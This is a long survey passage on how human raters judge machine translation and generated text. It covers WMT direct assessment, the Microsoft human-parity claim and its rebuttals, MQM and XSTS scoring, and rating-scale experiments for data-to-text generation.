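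Only one translation in each language pair clearly fitted the pattern of bias. The Chinese–English one had a faulty reference. The other was a Spanish translation of "A straightforward man". The machine wrote "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference was "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both are possible translations, but their meanings differ, so a rater who sees only the reference has good reason to mark the machine down.

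Averaged over many crowd workers, adequacy scores seem to depend little on wording shared with the reference. The experiment doesn't solve the problem of faulty references. It also used translations that varied widely in quality, and between two very good systems, a small effect of the reference could decide which ranks first.

#### Showing the source instead

In 2018 WMT ran a second evaluation in which bilingual raters used the same slider but saw the source sentence instead of the reference, so a faulty reference couldn't mislead them. In 2019 WMT adopted this version for its official results in translation out of English. Leaving out the reference also lets organisers have raters score the human translation alongside the systems' output, a comparison that later became important for claims that machines had matched human translators.

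Ma and colleagues had given several reasons for preferring a reference to the source text. Far more people can do the task if they need to know only one language. Working from the source is slower and harder, and scores may be inconsistent because raters know the source language to different degrees. Ma and colleagues also did not want to show both texts, because crowd workers would probably ignore the source or use it only some of the time.

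The first of these advantages applied mostly to English. In the 2018 campaign, about 42% of the crowd workers who rated English passed the hidden checks, compared with 22% for Russian and 10% for Chinese. For many other languages WMT relied on researchers anyway, and many of them could read English, so WMT lost few raters by showing them the source. In Fomicheva and Specia's experiment, the bilingual raters had also agreed with each other almost as well as raters who shared a reference.

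### Scores for whole documents

The 2017 paper that argued against the fluency question was mainly about scoring whole documents. Graham and colleagues wanted a better standard for testing quality estimation systems, which predict how good a translation is without a reference translation. WMT had based its 2016 standard on the changes human editors made when they corrected each sentence separately and then corrected the result as a continuous text. The score gave the second round of changes 13 times the weight of the first, and Graham and colleagues showed that the competing systems' results depended heavily on that number.

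Graham and colleagues proposed direct assessment instead. Crowd workers rated the adequacy of individual sentences from 62 documents machine-translated from English into Spanish. The researchers averaged the ratings for each sentence, then averaged the sentence scores to get a score for the document. They collected all the ratings twice to test whether the scores were repeatable. The two sets of document scores correlated at 0.901, with an average of 107 ratings per document in one run and up to 124 in the other.

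One run cost $109 on average, whereas a professional editor quoted between $1,422 and $2,728 for the same documents. The new scores also reordered the five competing programs. One that used information about the text's structure moved from last place to second, although none of the differences between programs was statistically significant.

The correlation of 0.901 shows that the scores were reliable, but the workers rated single sentences against single references and never saw a whole document. Graham and colleagues argued that this was enough because the professional who wrote the reference had read the whole source document, so each reference sentence would keep whatever it needed from the context. That helps when the reference spells out something that the machine got wrong, but not when two sentences are each acceptable alone and inconsistent together, for example because the machine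 translated the same name in two ways. Workers in both runs would miss such a problem, and the correlation between the runs would be just as high.

### The HUME team's objections

Critics of a different kind accepted that direct assessment gave consistent averages but thought that one number per sentence told developers too little. Birch, Abend and colleagues (2016), in *HUME*, proposed breaking adequacy down into parts. A linguist first divides the source sentence into units of meaning, such as an action and the people involved in it. A bilingual annotator then marks each word or fixed phrase in the translation as correct (green), partly correct (orange) or incorrect (red), and each larger unit as adequate or bad. If "man bites dog" becomes "dog bites man", all three words are green but the unit that joins them is bad. The score is

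HUME = (green units + adequate units + 0.5 × orange units) / all units

If six of eight units are green or adequate, one is orange and one is red, the score is 6.5 / 8, or about 0.81. The annotations also record exactly where the errors are, whereas direct assessment produces what Birch and colleagues call "a single opaque score".

HUME was tested on health texts translated from English into Czech, German, Polish and Romanian. Kappa between annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. It didn't fall for longer sentences, where agreement had been a persistent problem with ranking. These kappas aren't directly comparable with those for adequacy scores, since deciding whether one word is correct is a much smaller judgment than scoring a sentence.

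Birch and colleagues tried to collect direct assessments of the same translations for comparison. They obtained ten crowd ratings for most of the German and Romanian translations, but couldn't find enough workers for Czech or Polish, and called this "a severe practical limitation". The correlation between HUME and direct assessment scores was 0.70 for Romanian and 0.58 for German. It rose to 0.78 and 0.74 for the translations that two people had annotated with HUME.

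HUME needed only one or two annotators per translation, but they had to be bilingual and complete three hours of training. A typical sentence took them two to four minutes. Ten crowd ratings at about 25 seconds each take roughly as long in total, so the main difference was the kind of people an organiser had to find.

HUME's formula also gives every unit equal weight. In one of Birch and colleagues' examples, the translation has "by" where it should have "after", which changes the meaning of the sentence but counts as an error in only one unit. A rater giving a single adequacy score can treat this error as more serious than a wrong word ending.

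### Fluent errors and trust

HUME measures adequacy in more detail than WMT's single question, but it doesn't measure fluency either, because its annotators were told to ignore clumsy language if the meaning was clear. Fluency matters to readers who can't check a translation against the source, because it affects how much they believe it.

In a pilot survey, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) measured how different translation errors changed people's trust in a system. Participants saw good translations mixed with bad ones, which were either clumsy but accurate or fluent but inaccurate. The clumsy translations lowered trust sharply, while the inaccurate ones had much less effect. The study was small and measured stated trust rather than what people did with the translations, but its result is consistent with the later museum experiment.

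An adequacy score doesn't show which systems make mistakes that readers are likely to believe. In the Russian–English trial, PROMT and UEDIN-NMT scored 72.1 and 71.1 for adequacy, but UEDIN-NMT scored more than ten points higher for fluency. If readers judge a translation by how well it reads, they will be more likely to believe UEDIN-NMT's mistakes. Using fluency as a tie-breaker doesn't solve this problem, because the system whose errors are harder to notice then ranks higher. A developer who wanted to warn users about such a system would need both scores.

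## Professional raters and document context change the results, 2018 to 2023

WMT used direct assessment to compare translation systems with each other. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft used it to compare systems with people. They reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their machine translations were as good as professional human ones. Later that year, two other groups had people judge the same translations again, and both found evidence that the human versions were better.

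### The claim of human parity

Hassan and colleagues counted a system as having reached human parity if its scores on a test set did not differ significantly from those of human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Perfectly") to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. The sentences appeared in random order, without the articles they came from. Hassan and colleagues removed workers who missed deliberately degraded items, standardised the remaining scores and compared systems with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test at the 5% level.

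Each round had fifteen workers and covered nine translations of every sentence, six by machines and three by people. The main result pools three rounds on the same sentences, with at least 1,827 ratings per system. Microsoft's best system had an average z-score of 0.237, compared with 0.220 for the translators who had worked from scratch. The difference wasn't significant, so by this definition the system had reached parity.

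The definition makes parity easier to reach when ratings are few or noisy, because real differences are harder to detect. Hassan and colleagues also ran one round of ratings on each of three other samples of sentences, with just over 600 ratings per system in each round. The human translation scored higher than all of Microsoft's systems in all three, leading the best system by 0.012, 0.104 and 0.075. None of these leads was significant on its own, but together they are at least as consistent with a small human advantage as with parity.

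### Sentences and whole documents

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that raters missed errors because they saw each sentence alone. They asked professional translators with at least three years' experience to choose between Microsoft's translation and a human one, with ties allowed. One group judged adequacy against the Chinese source, while the other saw only the English and judged fluency ("Which text is better English?"). Both groups rated single sentences and whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

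| Question and unit | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 | 0.244 |
| Adequacy, documents | 74 | 22 | 104 | below 0.05 |
| Fluency, sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 | below 0.01 |
| Fluency, documents | 44 | 57 | 99 | below 0.001 |

The sentence figures come from only two translators per question, because Läubli and colleagues excluded people who had also read the sentences in the articles they came from. For adequacy, these two translators preferred the machine translation by 103 to 86 on sentences but the human translation by 49 to 36 on documents. The raters and the question were the same, so context probably caused the change, although most of the change came from one of the two translators.

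A rater who sees only one sentence of a document can't notice errors such as inconsistent names. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", but Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

The adequacy result for documents is weaker than its p-value suggests. The test assumes that every judgment is independent, but the judgments come from the same four people rating only 50 documents. When Läubli and colleagues combined the votes on each document, the human translation won on 25 documents and the machine translation on 16. The same test on those 41 documents gives a p-value of about 0.2. The fluency result is much stronger by this count, with the human translation winning on 33 documents and the machine translation on 12.

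The fluency raters preferred the human translation even on isolated sentences, where the adequacy raters showed no significant preference. This surprised Läubli and colleagues, since researchers regarded fluency as the main strength of neural systems. They suggest that the adequacy raters, most of them native speakers of Chinese, may have been lenient towards the machine's more literal English. Different people rated adequacy and fluency, so the experiment can't show whether the question or the raters caused the difference.

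Agreement between the translators was low, with a kappa of 0.13 or 0.14 in three of the four conditions and 0.32 for document fluency. They still caught nearly all the nonsense items planted as checks. Läubli and colleagues had not told them how to weigh different errors.

### Original language and expertise

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that only half of the test set's Chinese sentences came from Chinese news. WMT's translators had translated the rest from English news, so Microsoft's system was translating those sentences back into their original language. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and Toral and colleagues suspected that this half was easier for a machine to translate.

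Five people ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences from 49 documents. Two were professional translators, and three were bilingual researchers in language technology. They all read the sentences in order, with the neighbouring source sentences visible. The table gives TrueSkill scores, where higher is better.

| Judgments | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference |
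|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese originals, all five people | 1.939 | 1.199 | Yes |
| English originals, all five people | 0.772 | 1.059 | No |
| Chinese originals, professionals | 2.247 | 1.197 | Yes |
| Chinese originals, researchers | 1.324 | 0.940 | No |

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about five points higher than the machine translation on the 100-point scale, while for those originally written in English, the machine scored slightly higher. The five-point difference just missed significance in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06) but was significant in a model of the Chinese originals alone. This is the most direct evidence against the parity claim, because the reanalysis used ratings from the same raters, question and slider and changed only which sentences were counted.

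The evidence about expertise is more limited. On the first 18 documents, agreement (kappa) was 0.254 between the professionals and 0.130 among the researchers. Over all 49 documents, which only two of the researchers finished, the values were closer, at 0.265 and 0.196. One of the professionals was a native English speaker and all the researchers were native Chinese speakers, so language background may explain part of the difference.

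Both studies changed several things at once compared with Microsoft's evaluation:

| Change | Läubli and colleagues | Toral and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Professional raters | All raters were professionals, so there is no comparison | Compared with researchers, but only two people against three |
| Document context | Tested, with the same people judging both units for adequacy | Everyone had context, so there is no comparison |
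| Question | Adequacy and fluency, but with different people | One overall ranking |
| Response | Choice between two translations instead of a slider | Ranking of three translations instead of a slider |
| Original language | Chinese originals only | Tested, but the English originals came from only eight documents |

Toral and colleagues found that professionals preferred human translation when they had context. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) cites them as showing that this preference holds even in isolated sentences, which the study did not test. When Läubli and colleagues gave professionals isolated sentences, the adequacy judgments showed no advantage for human translation.

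Professional raters don't always find a large gap between human and machine translation. Fischer and Läubli gave ten in-house translators at an insurance company documents in which half the segments were human translations and half came from a system trained partly on insurance texts. The translators, who believed that everything was machine output, marked errors of terminology, omission and typography at similar rates in both halves. In English they corrected 24.7% of the machine's segments and 13.3% of the human ones. The difference was also significant in French, but in Italian they corrected slightly more of the human segments. The translators didn't mark mistranslations, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality. Still, a specialised system may well come closer to human quality than one for general news.

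### How MQM turns errors into a score

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a larger study at Google, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of the rater from the effect of the scale. They took 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments from WMT 2020, each with ten translations, some by humans. WMT had already scored these translations, and they collected three more sets of judgments from raters who could see the source and the whole document.

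Crowd workers and professional translators both used the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM), a scale from 0 to 6 with written descriptions for every second point. A translation scores 6 if its meaning and grammar are perfect, 4 if it keeps most of the meaning, perhaps with some grammar mistakes, 2 if it keeps some of the meaning, and 0 if it keeps almost none. Because one scale covers both meaning and grammar, a translation that keeps all the meaning but has very bad grammar has no obvious score.

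A separate group of professional translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that two European research projects had developed. MQM annotators don't choose a score. They highlight errors and give each a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't lose meaning. Freitag and colleagues asked for at most the five worst errors in a segment and gave them these penalties:

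| Marked error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to pick out separate errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark, such as a personal preference | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, averaged over the annotators, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. Suppose the source means "The committee will not publish its report on Tuesday", and the translation is "The comittee will publish its report on Tuesday ." with a space before the full stop. One annotator marks a major accuracy error for the missing "not", a minor spelling error and a minor punctuation error, for a total of 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A second overlooks the space and gets 6, and a third marks only the missing "not" and gets 5. The segment's score is (6.1 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 5.7.

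With a single slider, each rater decides privately how many spelling mistakes are as bad as a reversed meaning. Freitag and colleagues set the number at five for everyone. They tried penalties for major errors from 1 to 10, where 10 is the value in the MQM standard, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. They did not base the number on asking readers how much harm each error does.

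The definitions of severity also give accuracy errors more weight. A minor error is one that loses no meaning, so most fluency errors will be minor. In the Chinese–English data, 69.3% of accuracy errors were major, compared with 10.5% of fluency errors. Freitag and colleagues observe that scores based on accuracy errors alone rank the systems in almost the same order as the full scores, but this is partly because of how they defined the penalties.

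The errors raters mark in MQM can be used to calculate separate scores for accuracy and fluency, a distinction WMT had dropped, without asking raters two questions. Among the seven English–German systems, eTranslation ranked first for fluency but fourth for accuracy, while Tohoku's system ranked first for accuracy and second for fluency.

### The same translations under four evaluations

The four evaluations disagreed most about the human translations. The table shows where each human version came among the outputs in the study.

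| Evaluation | English–German, out of ten | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original scores | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th of 9 |
| Crowd workers, SQM | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd and 7th of 10 |
| Professionals, SQM | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st and 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals, MQM | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st and 2nd of 10 |

WMT's scores differ from the others in several ways. For Chinese–English, crowd workers compared the outputs with a reference, while for English–German, researchers and translators compared them with the source. The two SQM rows are a better test of the effect of expertise because the scale, source and context were the same. The professionals gave three ratings per segment instead of one, but that can't easily explain why the crowd workers gave all ten Chinese–English outputs nearly the same average, between 4.83 and 5.11.

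The English–German translation that moved from tenth to third was a deliberate paraphrase, in which linguists had changed the words and sentence structures of an existing human translation wherever they could. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check. But the WMT raters who ranked the paraphrase tenth were researchers and translators, so crowd workers aren't the only raters with this preference.

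The change from SQM to MQM mattered much less than the change of raters. The two scales have different units, so the gap between human and machine translations is better compared relative to the range of machine scores. For Chinese–English, the lower-scoring human translation led the best machine by 0.26 points with SQM, 1.9 times the machines' range of 0.14. With MQM, the lead was 1.41 points, 1.7 times the range of 0.82. MQM therefore did not widen the gap in relative terms, although Freitag and colleagues argue that it shows a larger one. They consider professional SQM sufficient for ranking systems in a campaign like WMT. On single segments, the two methods agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. MQM has the advantage that someone else can inspect the errors behind a score.

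Using these results to decide which method is best is somewhat circular. Läubli and colleagues said they assumed professional translation was still superior and wanted to know which evaluation could detect it. If researchers prefer a method because it puts human translations first, they can't use its results as independent proof that machines have not caught up. The marked errors are better evidence because anyone can check whether they are real. In English–German, machine translations received more than four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as human translations did, with the two standard human translations combined.

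MQM is expensive. The framework's guidelines estimate a cost of about $1 per segment for three annotators, or 33 cents per rating, whereas Graham and colleagues had paid crowd workers half a cent for a fluency rating. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking needs 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. Their work also changed which automatic metrics appeared most accurate.

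### Repairs to the single score

Other researchers kept one score per translation but defined it more precisely for raters. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) designed a scale called XSTS at Meta, described in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*. Raters judge how similar a source sentence and its translation are in meaning, without being told which is which.

| Score | Relation between the two sentences |
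|---|---|
| 5 | Exactly equivalent in meaning, style and level of formality |
| 4 | Equivalent in meaning, with small differences of expression |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, though unimportant details may differ |
| 2 | Some shared details, but important information differs or is missing |
| 1 | Very little in common, perhaps not even the topic |

The instructions give examples for each point. The pair "James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James" gets a 2, as do pairs of sentences with opposite meanings. This settles the question Denkowski and Lavie raised about a missing "not".

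Licht and colleagues left fluency out on purpose. They worked with many languages for which systems still lost a lot of meaning, and with social media posts that were often not fluent in the original. They also considered fluency more subjective.

To test the XSTS scale, professional translators rated 250 posts in six languages, translated into and out of English. Averaged over the languages, their agreement was higher with XSTS than with direct assessment, as measured by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

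| | Direct assessment | XSTS |
|---|---|---|
| Into English | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Out of English | 0.52 | 0.67 |

"Direct assessment" in this test meant a five-point scale, not a slider, and XSTS used a four-point version that merged the top two scores. When Graham and colleagues divided their slider scores into fewer categories, kappa rose, so some of the XSTS advantage may come from having one fewer point. Despite its higher average, XSTS had the higher kappa in only seven of the 12 directions, and its values ranged from 0.12 for Indonesian–English to 0.99 for English–Indonesian.

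Licht and colleagues also tried the scale with a human reference in place of the source. This version had the highest agreement for translation into English, at 0.54, but was poor at distinguishing human translations from machine ones.

#### Calibration items

The second part of XSTS is a set of 1,000 calibration items, which pair machine translations into English with English references. Raters for every language pair score the same items, and earlier raters had already agreed on what the scores should be. The adjustment is

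adjusted score = raw score + (agreed average of the calibration items − the raters' own average for them)

Licht and colleagues give all raters calibration items of the same quality. If the agreed average for these items is 3.0 and the raters gave 3.2, they were lenient, and the method subtracts 0.2 from all their other scores. Unlike a z-score, this method can distinguish a lenient rater from one who received good translations.

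The adjustments were sometimes large. The Hindi–English score fell from 4.94 to 4.64 and the Bulgarian–English score rose from 3.70 to 4.19, reducing the gap from 1.24 to 0.45. Calibration raised the correlation between the scores and BLEU from 0.80 to 0.85 across all directions. Licht and colleagues admit that they had no true scores for comparison, and BLEU is a poor substitute. The method also relies on the assumption that raters are as lenient when comparing English with Hindi as when comparing two English sentences.

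#### Labels on the slider

In 2022, WMT added SQM's descriptions to the 0 to 100 slider, a method called DA+SQM. According to Kocmi, Bawden and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT22)*, raters of translations into English still used plain direct assessment with a reference, while raters for the other language pairs used DA+SQM.

The evidence on whether the labels help is indirect. Freitag and colleagues' crowd workers had SQM's descriptions and still couldn't separate the Chinese–English outputs, so labels don't replace expertise. At WMT 2022, raters who scored the same items used the labelled slider in very different ways, but no second group scored those items with a plain slider, so the scores can't show whether the labels reduced the differences.

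### Which rater gets which documents

Knowles found that, as a side effect, the move to document context made standardised scores depend more on which systems shared a batch.

Including human translations in the data can change which differences between systems WMT reports as significant, as well as the order of close systems. WMT divides its rankings into groups, drawing a line wherever one system is significantly better than all those below it. When Knowles removed the human translations and recalculated the scores, the groups changed in 12 of the 25 rankings with document context and in 1 of the 21 without.

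Knowles also simulated replacing the human translations with a weaker system by lowering their raw scores, leaving the ratings of the systems discussed here unchanged. In the 2020 English–German results, AFRL's system was originally slightly ahead of PROMT's, but not significantly. When the human scores were divided by 1.5, AFRL was in a higher group than PROMT, but when they were divided by 2, PROMT was significantly better than AFRL.

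Something similar may have affected that year's official Chinese–English winner, VolcTrans. Its lead over the next systems disappeared as Knowles lowered the human scores. Among the nine outputs for which Freitag and colleagues list WMT scores, VolcTrans ranked first on standardised scores but fifth on raw ones, less than half a point below the highest. Professional raters, however, scored it the best machine system under both SQM and MQM, so WMT may have picked the right winner on unreliable evidence.

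Raters also scored different documents for different systems, and some documents are much harder than others. In the English–Lithuanian results for 2019, Knowles found documents on which nearly all the systems did badly but the human translation was still good. A system that happened to be rated on more of these documents would score lower even if it was no worse than the others, and standardising the scores can't reliably correct for that.

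Lo and Knowles (2023), in *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, measured how much of the instability comes from the choice of text alone. They replaced the human ratings with automatic metrics, which always give the same translation the same score, and checked whether WMT's samples ranked the systems in the same order as the full test set. Where WMT had sampled whole documents separately for each system, the order changed in 34 of 43 cases with the metric YiSi-1. When they instead gave every system the same passages and took a share of each document in proportion to its length, the order changed in 18 cases in a typical run. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show which helped more. A swap between two nearly equal systems also counts as much as a serious error.

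In 2022 WMT began using the same passages for all systems in some language pairs, taking at most ten segments from each document. This limit left long documents underrepresented. In the Ukrainian–Czech test set, documents of 50 or more segments made up 19% of the text but only 4% of the sample.

Returning to isolated sentences would make the rankings more stable, but raters would again miss errors that only context reveals. Knowles and Lo showed that making the surrounding translations worse could change the scores raters gave a sentence, even when its own translation stayed the same.

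Freitag and colleagues had avoided most of these problems by having each rater score all ten versions of every document they received. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* later made a proposal consistent with Knowles's recommendations on assigning raters. However, Knowles warns that raters scoring every version may tire of reading the same document in many similar translations, and a batch of manageable length can then cover only a few documents.

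## Ratings of summaries, stories, dialogue and other text, 2010 to 2026

When people rate a translation for adequacy, the source text or a reference fixes what it should mean. Other generated text is often less constrained. A weather forecast written from wind data has to match the data, and a summary has to match its source document. But a summary should leave out most of the document, so a scale that runs up to "all the meaning" doesn't suit it. A short prompt determines little of what a story should say, and two good replies to the same remark may have nothing in common.

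*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), an early version of the *HEDS 3.0* questionnaire, asks researchers whether their raters judged the output in its own right, relative to the system's input, or by some other standard. Adequacy is hard to ask about when the input contains little information, so researchers have to find another question.

Researchers' choice of criteria varies by task. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating longer texts, excluding translation. Evaluations of stories very often covered coherence, and evaluations of question answering mostly covered correctness. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the criteria from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. Engagingness and appropriateness were the human criteria most specific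 to dialogue, and lack of redundancy was the most specific to summaries. In line with Reiter's observations, fluency has become a less common criterion for both dialogue and summaries, and researchers working on summaries increasingly ask about omissions and factual errors.

The controlled experiments on how to ask people for ratings mostly used shorter texts generated from data, where the input determines what the output should say.

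### Scores and preferences

In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), Belz and Kow ran three pairs of experiments. The texts were wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, short phrases that identified one image from a set, such as "the small blue fan", and Wikipedia introductions in which a program had chosen how to refer to each person.

In one experiment of each pair, people scored one text at a time. In the other, they saw two texts side by side and moved a slider towards the better one, further if their preference was stronger. Each experiment had one question about how well the text read and one about how clear it was. For the images, the clarity question was called adequacy and was about how easily someone could find the right picture from the phrase.

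The table shows how many pairs of systems differed significantly under each method. It also gives Kendall's W, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how similarly the raters ranked the systems.

| Texts and criterion | Pairs separated, scores | Pairs separated, preferences | W, scores | W, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 0.543 | 0.717 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.760 | 0.725 |
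| Forecasts, clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 0.497 | 0.626 |
| Forecasts, readability | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Images, adequacy | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 0.471 | 0.573 |
| Images, fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 0.676 | 0.654 |

Preferences did better on clarity all three times. On fluency they made little difference to agreement.

The counts of separated pairs make preferences look better than they should, because the preference experiments collected 2.5 times as many judgments as the rating experiments for the forecasts and 3.5 times as many for the images. More judgments would have separated more systems with either method. Only the Wikipedia experiments were the same size, at 300 trials each, and there preferences separated seven more pairs on clarity and three fewer on fluency. However, raters in those experiments compared each system only with the original human text,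 which Belz and Kow think may partly explain the poor result for fluency.

The Wikipedia scores separated 27 pairs on fluency and 19 on clarity, which taken alone would suggest that the systems differed less in clarity. Preferences, however, separated 24 pairs on fluency and 26 on clarity, so raters probably found clarity harder to score. They were also less consistent with themselves when scoring clarity, with an average W of 0.53 for repeated judgments, compared with 0.69 for preferences. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have dropped the clarity question as less informative, when the problem was asking for scores rather than preferences.

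### Seven points or a line

The raters scored the image descriptions on a line with no numbers or ticks, and the software converted each position on the line to a score of up to 100. Raters used the line in very different ways. Belz and Kow measured this with the F-ratio, which divides the variation between groups of scores by the variation within them. For adequacy, the ratio was 13.1 when they grouped the scores by rater and 6.4 when they grouped them by system, so the scores depended more on the rater than on the system that wrote the text. Belz and Kow suspected that the unmarked line was the cause, and concluded in 2010 that comparing texts helped raters more than having a continuous scale.

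In *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, Belz and Kow (2011) compared the continuous line with a seven-point scale that had a description at each point. They reused the earlier image and forecast ratings and had different people repeat each task on the other scale.

Describing the points didn't remove the differences between raters. The F-ratio for raters of the images was 12.6 for adequacy with seven points, almost the same as with the line. For fluency it was 27.4 with seven points and 17.5 with the line. Standardising each rater's scores, as Graham and colleagues later did, would remove much of this variation on either scale.

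Otherwise the two scales gave similar results. The systems' average scores on the two scales correlated at 0.94 to 0.96. The line separated one more pair of systems than the other scale for image fluency, one more for forecast clarity and three more for forecast readability, but one fewer for image adequacy. Raters agreed with each other more when using the line in one of these four comparisons and less in the other three. This fits Graham and colleagues' finding from 2013 that a slider alone doesn't make raters more consistent. The raters strongly preferred the line, which is a reason to use it if the results are the same.

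Belz and Kow also had people repeat their own ratings, but the repeated ratings used the line scale only for image descriptions and the seven-point scale only for weather forecasts. The correlations between first and second scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. They can't show which scale is more stable, because the texts differed as well as the scales.

The image task allowed a separate experiment, of a kind most studies lack, in which people read the descriptions and tried to pick the intended image. Systems' average adequacy scores correlated with their readers' accuracy at 0.87, 0.91 and 0.93 in the three sets of ratings, while the correlations for fluency were between 0.3 and 0.5. The choice of question therefore mattered far more than the choice of scale. However, there were only eight sources of descriptions, two of them human, and the adequacy question more or less asked raters to predict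 whether readers would pick the right image. The practical lesson is that raters could predict whether a text would work for a reader when asked to, and their fluency scores were a poor substitute for that prediction.

### One task for all the questions, or one each

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, compared asking for several attributes at once with asking for them separately. They took 100 outputs from each of three neural systems that turn a structured set of facts into a sentence, and had three crowd workers rate each output for:

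- informativeness, their name for adequacy, meaning whether the output gives all the useful information in the input
- naturalness, their name for fluency, meaning whether a native speaker could have produced it
- overall quality, taking into account grammar, fluency, adequacy and anything else that matters

Workers rated the texts using a six-point scale, magnitude estimation or RankME. In magnitude estimation, a method from psychology, the rater compares each text with a reference text that has a fixed score. If the reference has a score of 100, a text that seems twice as good gets 200 and one that seems half as good gets 50, so the scale has no upper limit. In RankME, the worker uses magnitude estimation to compare all the systems' outputs for the same input, which also ranks them.

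In the first set-up, workers saw the input facts and gave all three scores in one task. In the second, each attribute had its own task, and workers judging naturalness didn't see the facts. The table shows how the correlations between the scores changed.

| Correlation between | Set-up | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Together | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
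| | Separate | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Together | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | Separate | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | Together | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| | Separate | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Novikova and colleagues conclude that rating each criterion in a separate task keeps workers' ratings of one from influencing their ratings of another. But naturalness and informativeness were nearly unrelated even when workers rated them together, so separate tasks had little to correct for those two, and the big change was in overall quality.

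On the six-point scale, workers' quality scores followed naturalness and had no relation to informativeness when they gave all three scores at once, but the reverse was true when they judged quality in a separate task. The texts and the question were the same in both set-ups, and the question told workers to consider both naturalness and informativeness. A researcher who had collected only the quality score would have measured something close to fluency in the first set-up and something close to adequacy in the second, with no way of telling which.

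Novikova and colleagues suggest that quality and informativeness stayed related because workers saw the input facts when rating both. If so, an overall score depends partly on what workers are shown. The experiment hid the facts and split the tasks together, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The agreement figures suggest a halo effect in the combined task. Novikova and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters give the same outputs the same scores and near 0 when their scores are largely unrelated. On the six-point scale, it was 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. Although the workers hardly agreed with one another on either question, their answers to the two questions were correlated.

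Having workers rate each attribute in a separate task raised agreement on quality to 0.41 on the six-point scale, 0.60 with magnitude estimation and 0.68 with RankME. Agreement on naturalness also rose, but only to 0.12, 0.27 and 0.42. Scores this unreliable can't correlate strongly with anything, so the near-zero correlations in the separate tasks don't prove that fluency has no effect on how people judge quality. Workers rated informativeness more consistently, with agreement between 0.59 and 0.93. It was also the only attribute on which separate rating ever lowered agreement, from 0.93 to 0.78 on the six-point scale.

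RankME was the only method that clearly ranked all three systems on quality. On informativeness, the top two systems tied under RankME but not under plain magnitude estimation. Novikova and colleagues also had workers tick one box if an output left something out and another if it added something. Of the three systems, Slug2Slug added information least often and TGen left it out least often. A single adequacy score combines both kinds of error, which may be why these two systems tied under RankME. Some WMT raters had asked for a similar split in 2006.

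### Sentences generated from meaning graphs

Some programs write sentences from a formal description of grammar or meaning. Researchers who work on these programs have often kept separate scales for adequacy and fluency, and their raters have sometimes been much more consistent than WMT's.

In *Further Meta-Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Surface Realization* (2010), Espinosa, Rajkumar and colleagues had two judges rate 2,114 versions of newspaper sentences on five-point scales. For adequacy, the judges considered whether a version conveyed all and only the meaning of the reference, so added information lowered its score. On the fluency scale, a 4 meant awkward phrasing or faulty punctuation, a 3 meant agreement errors or minor syntax problems, and a 2 meant major syntax problems such as missing words.

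Kappa between the judges was 0.60 for adequacy and 0.63 for fluency, compared with 0.226 and 0.250 in WMT's 2007 test. Espinosa and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the generally good quality of the sentences, which made them easier to judge. The descriptions on the fluency scale may also have helped. So may the judges' other task of correcting every sentence they didn't consider perfect, since this required them to look for errors. With only two judges, the study can't show which of these mattered, but it does show that separate five-point scores can be less noisy than WMT's were.

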